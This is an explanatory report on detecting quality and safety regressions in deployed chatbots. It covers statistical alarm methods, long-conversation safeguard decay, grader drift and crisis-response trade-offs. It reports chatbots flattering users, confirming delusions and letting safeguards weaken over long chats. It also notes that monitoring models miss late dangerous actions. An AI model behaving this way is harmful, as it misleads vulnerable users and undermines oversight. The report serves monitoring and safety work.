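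Anthropic again missed a fault in the spring of 2026, when a bug that erased Claude Code's earlier reasoning got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and the company's own daily use. The bug appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated changes hid it from staff. After the investigation began, Anthropic needed over a week to find the cause, and it credited users who had sent in specific, reproducible examples. In one of the most thorough analyses, which came from outside the company, Stella Laurenzo examined 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the assistant had moved from researching a problem before editing code to editing first (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact version the public gets.

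OpenAI had a similar experience with Codex in the autumn of 2025. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the team's main product metrics showed nothing wrong while public complaints grew. The team changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that produced the reply, and began sorting through more than 100 reports a day. They found that some older hardware performed slightly worse, and withdrew it. They also found a bug that made the model switch languages in under 0.25% of sessions, but no single large cause. The user johnzfitch writes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that the team also missed a fault that shipped on 1 October. johnzfitch reported the fault and its cause 99 days later.

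A complaint is far more useful with the model version, settings, time and server attached. Reviewing complaints is also easier to defend on privacy grounds than routine sampling, because the user has chosen to share the conversation. But people complain about replies they dislike, so someone whose delusion the chatbot is encouraging has little reason to press the thumbs-down button.

### Outside trackers

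Researchers outside a company can test whether its model has changed, and some of their methods are very cheap. Along with a reply, some developer interfaces return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest candidates for each word. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x" and asked for one token (a word or part of one) in return. Identical requests give slightly different numbers, partly because chips process them alongside other people's, so the method compares averages from an earlier and a later batch of requests:

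S = (1/n) × Σ |a₁ᵢ − a₂ᵢ|

Here a₁ᵢ and a₂ᵢ are the average log probabilities of candidate i in the two batches, and n is the number of candidates. A computer then shuffles the requests between the batches many times. If very few shuffles produce a difference as large as S, the model or something around it has probably changed.

The researchers checked 189 model services every hour for more than four months and flagged 36 likely changes at six providers. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check costs $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two earlier approaches. The method works only on services that return log probabilities, and 23% of the services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many models, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this requirement by finding prompts that produce different answers when repeated, so that a small change in the model changes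 how often each answer appears. Its test covered 131 services.

These trackers send only their own prompts, so they don't compromise users' privacy. But they can detect only that a chatbot has changed, not whether the change is harmful. They also usually test the developer interface, which may lack the consumer app's system prompt, memory and classifiers. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers and found that none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it serves is the one in its safety evaluations. Six had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it.

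The method may be more valuable inside a company, which can see every log probability and could check each group of servers after every change. An unplanned difference is worth investigating even before anyone knows whether it matters. xAI's chatbot Grok ran on altered system prompts in three incidents on the platform X in 2025. Chauvin and colleagues note that xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees.

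### When a long conversation goes wrong

Every signal described so far can hold steady while a chatbot gets worse within one conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as an exchange grows. In its example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

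In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (*JMIR Mental Health*, 2026), Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues argue that the danger often has no single tipping point. A minority of users seem to drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, through many replies that might each look acceptable. Morrin and colleagues want evaluators to score the whole dialogue turn by turn, recording when the first warning sign appears, whether the chatbot confirms a false belief and whether it keeps giving safety advice. They also doubt that transcripts are enough, because someone may be losing sleep or withdrawing from friends without the chatbot writing anything overtly unsafe, and two people in very different states can write similar messages. The researchers propose asking test participants how certain they feel and how strongly they want to continue, and linking donated transcripts to health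 records with consent. The article relies largely on reported cases, so it can't show how common this drift is.

The clearest experimental evidence concerns distress that emerges gradually. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested AI assistants in more than 7,400 scripted conversations. In each, a user asks for everyday help, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg, and drops five hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, such as "sorry slow, not sleeping well". The hints come either all together in the 21st message or one at a time, in every fifth message. Mental health support workers had defined an adequate reply, from gently suggesting support to putting the user's safety before the task, and another AI model graded the replies to the 21st message.

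| Model | Adequate replies, hints together | Adequate replies, hints spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

Both versions were equally long, so the drop comes from scattering the hints, not length alone. The standard was demanding, and GPT-5.5 at least suggested support in 71% of the conversations with scattered hints. Peart and colleagues tested the models without system prompts, reasoning or the extra safeguards of a consumer app. Even so, a company that tests only with explicit statements of distress could badly overestimate how well its chatbot will respond to ordinary users.

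*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that a safe first reply does not reliably predict later behaviour when a user keeps pushing. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) found that in health conversations, models held less firmly to their first answer as the user kept raising alternatives, and could end up endorsing a wrong self-diagnosis. Straight Arrow News' *Why some chatbots keep talking when they’ve stopped making sense* reports research in which chatbots failed simulated users with symptoms of mental illness 88% of the time, after an average of 9.21 turns. That study counted promises such as "I'll always be here" as failures, so 88% is not the share of conversations that became dangerous.

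The decline may be avoidable. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* found that a layered safety system did not perform significantly worse in conversations of 11 to 18 turns than in shorter ones, although 18 turns is still brief. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described "safety summaries", short notes that carry serious warning signs from one chat to the next. OpenAI reported that its wider set of updates had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its tests focus on acute danger, so these results are compatible with GPT-5.5's poor performance on scattered hints. The summaries also reduce users' privacy, which OpenAI tries to limit by keeping them only temporarily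 and using them only for serious safety concerns.

*A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues), presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, tested whether reminders help. The researchers invented nine users and ran a 12-turn conversation with each under three policies, for 27 conversations in all. One policy grounded the chatbot periodically, another gave it a safety persona once, and the third did nothing. AI judges scored how far the chatbot had confirmed unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4. Periodic grounding scored 0.55 points lower than no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73, p = 0.0078). It differed from the one-time persona by only 0.03 points, with an interval that included zero. The judges did not see the intervention prompts, but a separate check identified the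 policy from the chatbot's wording 55.6% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. With nine synthetic users and no human judges, the pilot gives a company a reason to test such reminders on its own product but little basis for choosing between them.

To monitor this kind of degradation, a company should report its failure rates by conversation length. If 1% of conversations run past 100 turns and the failure rate in those rises from 2% to 20%, the overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.18%. Staff should also track compaction, in which software replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary to save space. Tibo found that Codex performed worse the more often this happened in a session. A model that monitors the chatbot may also perform worse in long conversations. Straight Arrow News cites research by Anthropic in which models looking for subtly dangerous actions missed them up to 30 times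 more often when the actions came late in a long interaction.

### Why satisfaction can rise as safety falls

The ratings, session lengths and return visits that companies already collect can improve even as a chatbot becomes less safe. People rate how a reply feels at the time, but bad advice may do harm later, outside the chat. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 11 widely used models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did, even when the users described deceiving someone. They also cite a three-week experiment in which people with a deliberately sycophantic assistant became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. A chatbot that starts to flatter its users may therefore get better ratings and longer conversations, and its safeguards are weakest in longer conversations. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn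 from its failed ChatGPT update* explains that, before OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025, training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

Safety changes can also lower engagement. Straight Arrow News mentions reports that users were leaving Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, after safety changes made its bots less compelling. A team that watched only engagement would have mistaken those changes for degradation.

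Heavy use is ambiguous as well. In a four-week trial with 981 participants, also cited by Peart and colleagues, those who used an assistant more each day reported more loneliness and less socialising. Loneliness may have led them to use it more, but rising hours would not be a good sign either way. OpenAI says it does not measure ChatGPT's success by time spent or clicks.

Engagement is still a useful signal because a sudden fall can reveal a fault that annoys people. The Codex team looked at hourly user retention when it was searching for faulty hardware. But staff should never dismiss another alarm just because engagement has risen.

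### Signals for a hypothetical service

The hypothetical company with 500 nightly test questions could build the following set of signals. It should start with those that don't require private messages, and attach version and server details to user reports from the first day, because it can't reliably add them later.

| Signal | Detects | Delay | Misses | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed and empty replies, by server group | Outages and broken releases | Minutes | Fluent but bad answers | Very low |
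| Short requests reaching servers for long texts | Misrouting | Minutes | Faults on the correct servers | Very low |
| Replies in the wrong alphabet, by model and language | Corrupted output | Under an hour | Anything that reads normally | Low; software scans replies |
| Log probability check on each server group | Unplanned changes | About an hour | Whether the change does harm | None |
| Replies that a classifier flags, by feature and conversation length | Sudden shifts in behaviour | Hours | Small rises in rare dangers | Medium; software reads every message |
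| 500 test questions sent to each server group | Known kinds of failure | One night | Failures nobody wrote a question for | None |
| 50 scripted conversations of 40 turns, with scattered hints of distress | Safeguards that weaken during a chat | One night | Drift over weeks | None |
| Sharp falls in return visits | Faults that annoy users | Days | Flattery and dependence | Low; needs usage records |
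| 300 real conversations graded each week, half random and half flagged | Subtly bad advice | One to two weeks | Very rare dangers | High; people read private chats |
| User reports with version and server attached | Faults that the tests miss | Days to weeks | Harm that users welcome | Medium; users choose what to share |
| Outside trackers and independent audits | Changes the company missed or did not announce | Hours to months | Most changes specific to the consumer app | None, unless users donate their chats |

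## Setting alarm thresholds

A chatbot's scores vary from hour to hour even when nothing is wrong, so an alarm threshold has to allow for random variation. Statisticians long ago developed methods, mostly for factories, to calculate how often a given threshold will cause false alarms and how long it will take to detect a real fault. These methods carry over to chatbots, but they rest on assumptions that often don't hold for a public chatbot.

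### Control charts

A control chart plots a measure over time against a limit that it should rarely cross while nothing is wrong. Suppose the hypothetical company has a model grade 2,000 randomly chosen replies every hour, and 1% of replies are normally harmful. The average hour will contain 20 harmful replies, but some will contain 15 or 26. The standard error measures how far a sampled rate typically strays from the true one. For a normal rate p and n graded replies, it is

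√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.01 × 0.99/2,000) ≈ 0.22 percentage points

By convention, the limit is three standard errors above the normal rate. That comes to 1.67%, so the alarm goes off at 34 harmful replies in an hour.

If the hourly rates followed a normal distribution, a healthy chatbot would have a 0.135% chance of crossing this limit in any given hour, or about once every 740 hours. If an update raised the true rate to 1.5%, the average hour would have 30 harmful replies, still under the limit, and the chance of 34 or more would be about 25%. The alarm would therefore take about four hours to go off, on average. On a service that sends a million replies an hour, users would receive nearly 20,000 extra harmful replies during those four hours.

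The normal distribution is only an approximation here. The binomial distribution gives the exact chance of at least 34 harmful replies from a healthy chatbot:

P(X ≥ 34) = Σ C(2,000, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.256%

The sum runs over every k from 34 to 2,000, and C(2,000, k) is the number of ways to pick k replies out of 2,000. False alarms actually come about every 391 hours, almost twice as often as the approximation predicts. The approximation is off because counts of rare events have a longer tail above the average than below it. SAS's *PCHART Statement*, part of a manual for statistical software, describes setting the limit either as a multiple of the standard error or from a chosen probability. For rare harms, the company should start from the probability. An alarm at 35 replies would give one false alarm every 711 hours, close to what the engineers wanted, and would take five hours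 to detect the rise.

Grading more replies reduces both errors. At 8,000 replies an hour, the limit falls to 1.33% and the alarm detects a rise to 1.5% in just over an hour, but grading costs four times as much.

Two mistakes make false alarms more common than these figures suggest. The first is treating replies from the same conversation as independent, when they tend to go wrong together. If the sample holds ten replies from each conversation and the correlation between them is just 0.1, the real standard error is 38% larger than the formula gives, and false alarms come about every 68 hours. Sampling one reply per conversation avoids this. The second mistake is trusting a hasty estimate of the normal rate. A company that grades replies for one day might easily measure 0.95% when the true rate is 1%. It would then set its limit at 33 replies and get a false alarm every 221 hours.

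### Two hundred measures at once

A company that breaks down its rates by feature, language, model version and server group can end up with hundreds of charts. With 200 independent measures like the one above, the expected number of false alarms is 200 × 24 × 0.00256, or about 12 a day, while the normal approximation gives between six and seven. At least one false alarm goes off in 40% of hours. An engineer who needs 40 minutes to check each one would spend eight hours a day on them, which leads to alarm fatigue. Real measures overlap, so false alarms tend to arrive in bunches, but the daily average stays the same.

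A higher limit reduces false alarms but delays detection. If each chart alarms only at 42 harmful replies, the 200 charts together produce one false alarm about every 20 days, but a rise to 1.5% harmful replies on one chart takes 47 hours to detect, on average.

### Adding up small excesses

A control chart judges each hour alone and ignores the fact that the previous three were also a little high. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the excess:

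Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the number of harmful replies in hour t, and k is the amount the company subtracts every hour, which is the usual number of harmful replies plus an allowance. The total can't fall below zero, and the alarm goes off when it reaches a threshold h. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, recommends an allowance of half the rise the company wants to detect. For a rise from 20 harmful replies an hour to 30, the allowance is 5 and k is 25.

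Suppose the three hours after a bad update contain 28, 31 and 29 harmful replies. None reaches 34, so the control chart raises no alarm. The CUSUM goes from 3 to 9 to 13, so with h set at 11 it raises an alarm in the third hour. The table compares the two methods on the same hypothetical service. The single-hour figures come from exact binomial probabilities, and the CUSUM figures are rounded.

| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a rise to 1.5% |
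|---|---|---|
| One control chart, alarm at 34 replies | 391 hours | 3.9 hours |
| One CUSUM, alarm at a total of 11 | 510 hours | 2.9 hours |
| 200 control charts, alarm at 42 replies | 475 hours across all 200 | 47 hours |
| 200 CUSUMs, alarm at a total of 23 | 480 hours across all 200 | 5.3 hours |

The CUSUM detects a lasting fault an hour sooner when monitoring a single measure and almost two days sooner when monitoring 200. The gain is larger with 200 measures because evidence of the fault keeps accumulating and soon passes even a much higher threshold.

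The CUSUM's advantage also grows as the rise gets smaller. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives average delays for a CUSUM with a smaller allowance, assuming normally distributed data. A control chart takes 44 readings to detect a rise of one standard error, which here means from 1% to 1.22%, while the CUSUM takes about 10. For a rise of three standard errors, the control chart is slightly faster, at 2.0 readings against 2.6, so engineers often run both.

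If the engineers have described the data correctly, no method can do much better than the CUSUM. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that the CUSUM's delay approaches the theoretical minimum as false alarms become rarer. A wrong description can make the delay much longer. In the paper's test of detecting where hallucination begins within a single reply, a CUSUM that wrongly assumed normally distributed data took 41 tokens to raise an alarm, while the theoretical minimum was 1.3.

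### Looking at the data again and again

Ordinary statistical tests are designed for a fixed amount of data, checked once. Monitoring software checks the data every hour or after every reply, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that a fixed-size test repeated for long enough will eventually raise a false alarm even if the model never changes. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested 60 streams of graded replies in which nothing had changed. A rolling test at the 5% level, repeated with each new observation, raised a false alarm on 75% of them.

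Sequential tests allow for repeated looks from the start. The classic version compares two hypotheses, for example that a new model's harmful-reply rate is 1% or that it is 1.5%. After every reply, the software updates the ratio between the probability of the data under the second hypothesis and under the first. A harmful reply multiplies the ratio by 1.5, and a harmless one multiplies it by 0.985/0.99, or about 0.995. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, gives the approximate boundaries:

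- Conclude that the rate is 1.5% when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α.
- Conclude that it is 1% when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α).
- Between the two, keep grading.

Here α is the acceptable chance of flagging a healthy model, and β is the acceptable chance of passing a bad one. With α at 1% and β at 10%, the boundaries are 90 and about 0.1. The test would need roughly 3,500 replies on average to flag the bad model and 2,300 to pass the healthy one. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 6,000 in both cases.

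Other sequential tests have no lower boundary and can run indefinitely. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes one such test, E-valuator, which scores an answer while the model is still producing it and raises an alarm when a ratio of this kind reaches 1/α. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1% chance of ever holding $100, however long they play. While the model is healthy, the ratio behaves like this gambler's money, so a threshold of 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever causing a false alarm. The guarantee weakens somewhat when engineers have to estimate the probabilities from past data, as they almost always do.

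This guarantee is stronger than that of a CUSUM, which is certain to give a false alarm eventually. However, a sequential test keeps counting old evidence, which can delay an alarm. After a healthy week, the simple ratio above would be so small that a rise to 1.5% would take about six days to bring it up to 100. A CUSUM avoids this delay by returning to zero whenever the evidence favours a healthy model. It therefore suits a service that runs for years, while a sequential test suits a time-limited decision, such as whether to release an update more widely.

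### Testing for a silent change

A two-sample test checks whether two batches of data could have come from the same source, without needing a known normal rate. *You've Changed* (2025) applies one to text from models that outsiders can observe only through their replies. It measures features of the writing in an earlier and a later batch, then compares them with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between a feature's two cumulative distributions. Detecting a change is harder if the provider switches models while the later batch is being collected, because that batch then contains text from both.

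Repeated testing also produces false alarms. Hourly tests of 189 services at the usual 5% level would produce about 227 a day. Chauvin and colleagues monitored that many services through their log probabilities, comparing each day's readings with the previous day's. They flagged a change only if the difference exceeded its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations and was above a fixed minimum size. They chose such a strict rule because they could not confirm their results. When they asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, so the method's real false alarm rate is unknown.

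A company can afford a more sensitive test on its own models, since its release records show which changes it intended.

### How many users a staged release needs

When a company releases an update to only some of its users first, the size of that group determines which harms it can notice. If the new version seriously harms a proportion p of its users each day, the chance that n users pass a day without a case is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. For a harm that affects one user in 10,000 each day, the company therefore needs about 30,000 users in the group to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case in a day.

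By the rule of three, if none of n users is harmed, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below 3/n. For a service with two million daily users, one day without a case would mean 95% confidence that the daily rate is below 1.5 per million users.

| Share on the new version | Users | Highest daily rate consistent with no cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| 10% | 200,000 | 1 in 67,000 |
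| 50% | 1,000,000 | 1 in 333,000 |
| 100% | 2,000,000 | 1 in 667,000 |

A company that relies on a live release to discover a harm should expect about three people to suffer it by the time the company has a 95% chance of having seen a case, no matter how rare the harm is. This assumes staff learn of every case. If only one harmed user in 20 complains, the company needs 20 times as many users to reach the same 95% chance, and should expect about 60 people to be harmed. This is a strong reason to test for severe harms before release.

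A single case also proves little if the old version sometimes caused the same harm. To show that a rate has doubled from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, with the same error rates as before, the company would need about 200,000 users on the new version and a reliable figure for the old one. Changes in more common faults take less data to detect. If the company measures both versions at once, it needs about 12,900 graded replies from each to distinguish a harmful-reply rate of 1.5% from one of 1%.

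A fault that appears only after weeks of use will not show up in one day, even with a million users. Holding each rollout stage for longer helps catch such faults. People who volunteer for early versions may also differ from other users, and choosing users at random helps with this problem.

### When the grader is wrong

All these calculations assume that the grading model is right about every reply. If it is right 99% of the time, for harmful and harmless replies alike, it will report

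0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.98%

when the true rate is 1%, and half of the replies it flags will be harmless. *A New p-Control Chart with Measurement Error Correction* (2022) makes the same calculation for a true rate of 5%, which appears as 5.9%. A company that kept its limit at 1.67% would get an alarm in about five hours out of six. If it sets a new limit from the measured rate, the false alarms become rare again, but the extra noise means that a rise to 1.5% takes about ten hours to detect instead of four.

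A grader that changes causes more confusion than one that is consistently a little wrong. If the supplier updates the grader without notice, the chatbot's score can fall even though its replies are just as good. Li's solution is to have the current grader regularly rescore a fixed set of replies, called anchors, that people have already graded. The replies and the human grades stay the same, so the gap between the grader's scores and the human grades can shift only if the grader has changed.

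Li tested this on two public datasets, using a real model update that made grading more lenient. With 200 anchors, and one re-scored for every five items, the method detected the update in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. With 50 anchors, re-scored a quarter as often, it detected the update in only 7% of runs. Li also tuned a classical detector to keep false alarms low, and it detected the update in 8% of runs on the first dataset.

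A stricter grading prompt was a harder test because it lowered the chatbot's apparent scores, which could set off the main alarm. On the first dataset, the method wrongly identified the chatbot as the cause in 29 of 120 runs. Waiting for up to 300 more items before identifying a cause reduced this to 10. The product faults in these experiments were artificial and the graders all came from Google's Gemini family, so the exact rates may differ in other settings. The anchors are cheap, though, and a company could reuse them for years if its standards stay the same.

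Graders can also fail by giving no score. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes reasoning models that use up their token budget before they give one. If the monitoring software counts a missing score as a safe reply, the measured rate of harmful replies falls when the grader stops working. The company should set a separate alarm for missing scores.

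### When users ask different questions

A chatbot's harmful-reply rate can rise without any change in the chatbot. Suppose 2% of messages ask about medicines and 10% of the replies to them are harmful, while the rate for everything else is about 0.8%, making the overall rate 1%. If an outbreak raises that share of messages to 7%, the overall rate climbs to 1.46%. A control chart of the overall rate could show the same rise after a bad update. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) argues that harmless shifts should not set off costly interventions and points to newer tests that respond only to changes that worsen performance.

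These tests would not settle the matter here, because the alarm is correct. More people are receiving harmful medical advice than a week earlier. But a rollback would not help, since the old version answers medical questions just as badly. Restricting medical answers or sending those questions to a more cautious model might help.

Comparing each hour with the same hour a week earlier removes regular patterns, such as a rush of homework questions on Sunday evenings, but not the effects of news. Tracking each topic separately works better. In the example, the rate for medical questions stays at 10%, so the engineers know that the mix of questions has changed and the model has not. In one of Li's experiments, quality fell on a single topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop at any of the three sampling rates tested, while a monitor that tracked topics separately did. However,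 tracking topics separately adds more measures, so each one needs a higher threshold.

The most reliable way to check whether an update caused a change is to keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on the old version. Both groups see the same news and ask similar questions, so a lasting difference between them almost certainly comes from the update.

### Alerting a person and stopping automatically

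*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) suggests several responses to an alarm, including human review, a fallback and suspending a feature. A human reviewer can tell an outbreak from a bad update, but may be asleep or busy with another alarm. Software responds immediately, but it also acts on false alarms. A company can use both by setting two thresholds on the same measure, one for each. The thresholds for the CUSUM in the earlier example might look like this:

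| CUSUM total | Response | False alarms from one measure | Average delay after a rise to 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Page the duty engineer | One in three weeks | 2.9 hours |
| 25 | Reverse the update automatically | One in 26 years | 5.7 hours |

At a true rate of 1.5% the total grows by about five an hour, so the engineer has nearly three hours between the page and the automatic rollback. She can cancel the rollback if she is sure nothing is wrong with the update. If she misses the page, the software rolls the update back automatically. If 3% of replies were harmful, the total would pass 25 within the first hour about nine times in ten.

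The 26-year figure applies to one measure with a steady normal rate. If any of 200 measures could trigger a rollback, an unnecessary one would happen about every seven weeks. Raising the automatic threshold to 35 would reduce that to about once in ten years but add two hours to the delay. Alternatively, the company could let only a few well-understood measures trigger a stop and use the rest to page someone.

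The assumption that the normal rate stays steady is the weaker one. The outbreak described above would push the total past 25 in about seven hours, and the automatic stop would reverse a harmless update. The stop should therefore also require the new version to be doing worse than the old one over the same period. At 2,000 graded replies an hour from each version, a fixed-size comparison would take about six and a half hours, and a sequential one would usually take less. The company can skip this check for faults that don't depend on what users ask, such as empty replies.

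The two thresholds can be fairly close together when the automatic response is to reverse a partial release, which has little effect on users. A statistical alarm alone rarely justifies shutting down the whole service.

After a repaired update goes out, the alarm should be more sensitive for a while, in case the repair did not work. One simple method, described in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, is to start the CUSUM at half its threshold instead of zero. With the textbook's settings, the average delay in detecting a rise of one standard error falls from 10.4 readings to 6.4, while the average interval between false alarms shortens only from 465 readings to 430.

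## Responding when a user appears to be in crisis

To find one person who may be in immediate danger, software has to score individual conversations instead of averaging across thousands. Most of the people it flags may not be in danger, so the right response depends as much on how it affects them as on how it helps someone in crisis.

### From a message score to a human reviewer

Detection usually begins with a classifier that scores each message for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or violence. A keyword list would be simpler to run, but it would flag "this homework is killing me" and miss "my family would be better off without me". Classifiers that account for meaning also make mistakes. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had sometimes shown replies it should have blocked, usually because a classifier had rated the content as less serious than it was.

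Many messages are ambiguous without their context. A request for help with a letter to a sister looks ordinary unless the user wrote an hour earlier that he would not be here tomorrow. The classifier therefore needs to read the whole conversation, and sometimes earlier ones. OpenAI's safety summaries carry warning signs from one chat to the next. In OpenAI's tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, safe replies improved by 39% where signs of suicide or self-harm were spread over several conversations, and by 52% where the danger was to other people. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A false note that someone is suicidal could affect how the chatbot treats that person for as long as the company keeps the note.

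In the last stage, a human reviewer can often recognise a joke or a chapter of a novel that the software has misread. Review takes minutes or hours, though, and a stranger reads what the user may have thought was private. Companies therefore tend to reserve it for decisions with serious consequences, such as contacting a relative or the police.

### Responses in rising order

The mildest response is to change what the chatbot says. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models not to give instructions for self-harm and to answer in a supportive tone. ChatGPT directs people who express suicidal intent to a crisis line (988 in the US, Samaritans in the UK). Anthropic displays a banner with local helplines when a classifier detects possible risk in a conversation with Claude, and Character.AI added a similar pop-up in 2024.

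A company can also move the conversation to a stronger model. In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some sensitive chats to models that reason for longer before they answer. Some users objected when they noticed ChatGPT had switched models without asking.

A stronger response is to alert someone else. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive an alert when ChatGPT detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar option for adults, who can nominate another adult as their contact. The nominee has a week to accept. If the software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation themselves. A small team of trained reviewers then reads the case, aiming to do so in under an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious,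 the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way. The message includes none of the chat.

A crisis pause goes further because it cuts off the user's access to the chatbot. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists a compulsory pause among its safeguards, although ChatGPT suggests breaks during long sessions. Claude can permanently end a conversation, but Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) explains that the feature is for persistent abuse and that Claude should not use it when someone may be at imminent risk.

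Calling the emergency services is the most drastic response. If OpenAI's reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, they may refer it to the police. In August 2025 the company was not referring self-harm cases, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private. The next month its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would contact the authorities if a user under 18 was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach the parents.

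| Response | Use by late 2026 | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive reply | ChatGPT, Claude | A slightly odd answer |
| Crisis line | ChatGPT, Claude, Character.AI | Mild irritation |
| Stronger model | ChatGPT | Slower replies and a change of tone |
| Alert to a parent | ChatGPT, for linked teenagers | Loss of privacy, possibly to an abusive parent |
| Alert to a trusted contact | ChatGPT, for adults who opt in | Embarrassment and needless worry |
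| Crisis pause | Not a listed safeguard at OpenAI or Anthropic | Loss of the conversation |
| End of conversation | Claude, but not for users at imminent risk | Loss of the conversation and a sense of rejection |
| Emergency services | OpenAI, for threats to others and some teenagers | A police visit or a forced stay in hospital |

Banning a user does not always prevent harm. *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis for state lawmakers by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, recounts that OpenAI banned a Canadian user after its systems flagged her posts about gun violence, but did not tell the Canadian police. Eight months later, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then discovered that she had opened a second account.

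### Ten thousand false alarms a week

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. On a service with one million weekly users, that would be 1,500 people a week. Suppose the company treats all of them as being in danger, and that its software detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

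- True alerts: 0.90 × 1,500 = 1,350
- False alerts: 0.01 × 998,500 = 9,985
- People in danger whom the software misses: 150

Only about one alert in eight concerns someone in danger, even though the classifier is right about 99% of users. People who are not in danger outnumber those who are by 666 to one, so mistakenly flagging even a small share of them produces more alerts than flagging everyone in danger.

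Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% substantially changes the results. The table assumes that a reviewer spends ten minutes on each alert and has 30 hours a week for reviews.

| | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts per week | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| False alerts per week | 9,985 | 999 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 12% | 57% |
| Hours of review per week | 1,889 | 391 |
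| Reviewers needed | 63 | 13 |

Thirteen reviewers could read a week's alerts within the week, but they might not read them in time to help anyone. The better classifier raises about 14 alerts an hour on average. If twice as many arrive late in the evening, each hour's alerts take four hours and 40 minutes to read, so at least five reviewers must be on duty then. Keeping five on duty around the clock takes a staff of 28.

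If the company reached 0.1% only by raising the threshold on the old classifier, detection might drop to 60%, and the software would miss 600 people a week instead of 150.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. At that scale, human review of every alert would take more than 10,000 reviewers, even with the better classifier. OpenAI describes its review team as small, so the team must be reading nowhere near every alert. OpenAI can limit the work by reviewing only the most serious cases and those where it has someone to notify.

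The same figures help a company choose a response. Let B be the average benefit of a response to a person in danger, and H the average harm to someone who is not. With 1% false alarms, the response does more good than harm only if

1,350 × B > 9,985 × H

so B must be at least 7.4 times H. With 0.1% false alarms, B needs to be only 0.74 times H. Showing a crisis line easily passes the stricter test, because H is close to zero. Sending the police on the strength of a classifier's score probably fails it. Most of the 1,500 people will not attempt suicide that week, which lowers the average benefit, and an unexpected police visit can do serious harm. Human review improves the ratio by removing false alerts before anyone acts on them.

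### Samaritans Radar and school monitoring

On 29 October 2014, years before chatbots became popular, the British charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, a free app that alerted Twitter users when someone they followed might be in crisis. It scanned the public tweets of everyone a subscriber followed for phrases such as "hate myself" and "tired of being alone", then emailed the subscriber about any match. A few thousand people signed up, and the app monitored more than a million accounts without notifying their owners or getting their consent.

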